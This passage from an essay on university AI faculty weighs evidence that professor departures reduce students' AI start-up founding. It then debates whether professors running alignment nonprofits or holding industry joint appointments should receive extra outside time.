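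Gofman and Jin then followed 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and started AI companies. For each university and year, they calculated the share of AI professors who had left, and tested whether fewer later graduates became founders when that share was higher. They controlled for year, computer science department ranking, and lasting differences between universities, such as distance from Silicon Valley.

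Departures of tenured professors mattered when they happened four to six years before a student graduated. When the share of such departures was one standard deviation higher, there were nearly 5 per cent fewer founders, and their companies raised 20 per cent less early funding, or about $1.66 million each. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect, and neither did those of untenured professors.

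In a Journal of Finance paper, Gofman and Jin (2024) think the most likely explanation is that students missed out on specialist knowledge, and they tested several alternatives. The effect was stronger for the 87 per cent of founders who had started their companies outside the university's city, which suggests that the local economy wasn't responsible. There was no sign that other software start-ups had suffered, and the universities continued to attract doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships, so a general decline at the universities also seems an unlikely cause. These checks make the explanation credible, though a study of this kind can't exclude every other cause.

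The results are only indirect evidence about dual roles. Starting a company is a narrow measure of what students gain from a professor, and a poor one for students who want to do safety research. The effect is also small in absolute terms, since the average university in the sample produced about two AI founders every three years. LinkedIn also missed some professors, covering 71 per cent of them on average at four universities where Gofman and Jin checked.

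The study's biggest limitation is that it counts a professor who took a part-time job at Google the same as one who resigned, so it can't show whether keeping a professor part time protects students. The timing doesn't support the critics' claim about supervision either. Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, a summary of the research, reports that the harm was greatest when professors left before the students enrolled. Those students never met the professor, so poor supervision by that professor can't explain the harm. A student whose supervisor left in their third year might have waited months for comments on a draft, but the study didn't measure that.

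People also disagree about how much departures explain the shortage of AI teachers. In a study covered by Inside Higher Ed, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology blamed universities for hiring too slowly to keep up with student demand. They said AI experts were still interested in academic careers. If so, a department that loses half of a professor's time could hire someone to cover it, provided the university allows it.

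Gofman and Jin's data end in 2018, when far fewer people worked on AI. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the students of full-time professors, part-time professors and professors who left. Comparing the same professors' students before and after the professors took an outside post would be much more informative about supervision than counting start-ups.

### Should nonprofit safety work get more time?

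Some people will find it perverse to hold a professor who runs an alignment nonprofit to the same limit as one who consults for an advertising company. They can argue that public universities exist to serve the public, and that the University of California's own policy says faculty have an obligation to use their expertise for public service. In their view, a nonprofit that publishes its research and gives away its software does this directly, and nobody can take a profit from it. They would add that if advanced AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years, as many alignment researchers believe, an extra day a week on preventing it is worth more than another day of committee work. The limit on outside time, on this view, was meant to stop professors from neglecting a public job for private gain, so it makes little sense when there is none.

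A student who waits six weeks for comments on a chapter loses the same amount of time whatever cause the supervisor was working for. The university's policy requires public service only "within limits", and it limits unpaid work as well as paid work. Someone would also have to decide which causes deserve more time. Nonprofit status would not settle this, because it is mainly a matter of tax law and an organisation that campaigned for faster AI development could have it too. A university that allowed 80 days for work with an alignment nonprofit and 39 for work with that organisation would be ranking its professors' opinions about AI, which is a bad position for a university.

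Supporters of leniency argue more convincingly that strict limits may lose the university more of a professor's time than flexible ones. A professor who can't get three days a week for a nonprofit may resign, and students then lose their supervisor entirely. Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington said, "Having half a faculty member is better than having zero." Murfet's move from Melbourne to Timaeus shows that people do leave for alignment nonprofits, although his reasons aren't public.

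UIDP's *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024) describes an exception to the university's leave policy at Lazowska's computer science school. Professors who have used the normal two years of leave can apply for more, subject to annual review. They can spend up to a third of their time on leave indefinitely, or up to half for as long as four years, after which they must go down to a third or permanently give up half of their post. Students who work with such a professor within the professor's industry job get an additional faculty adviser. In January 2024, 19 of the school's 75 tenured and tenure-track professors had joint jobs.

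Lazowska said there had been no significant problems in eight years. But he helped build the programme's reputation, and UIDP is a membership organisation that promotes partnerships between universities and industry, so neither is neutral. Nobody seems to have published the students' view.

Whether flexibility saves time depends on how many professors would otherwise leave. Suppose ten professors each want to spend half their time at a nonprofit. If the university lets them, it keeps the equivalent of five full-time professors. If it refuses and three resign, it keeps seven. If it refuses and eight resign, it keeps two. In general, when professors want to spend a share *s* of their time elsewhere, and a share *r* of them would resign if refused, the flexible policy keeps more of their time only if

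*r* > *s*.

Letting professors spend half their time elsewhere leaves a university with more faculty time than refusing would if more than half of those who want the arrangement would otherwise leave. If they would be away a third of the time, the threshold is a third. In Washington's case, if all 19 professors were away half the time, the exception would have needed to keep at least ten of them from leaving.

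If a professor resigns because the university won't let them go part time, the department can eventually replace them, which favours a strict policy. A flexible policy may also tempt professors to go part time who would have been content to stay full time. But a professor who stays only because the university refused may quietly put the extra hours into the nonprofit anyway, and the university would then be paying a full salary for half a job. If the professor officially goes part time, the department can spend the other half of the salary on teaching.

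The reply applies equally to companies, however. They pay more than nonprofits, so their offers are probably harder to refuse, and the professors in Washington's programme worked for firms such as Google, Meta and NVIDIA. The reply supports letting professors reduce their appointments, with a matching cut in pay and a second supervisor for their students, but it doesn't justify giving a nonprofit's chief executive more outside days on a full salary than a colleague who works for a company.
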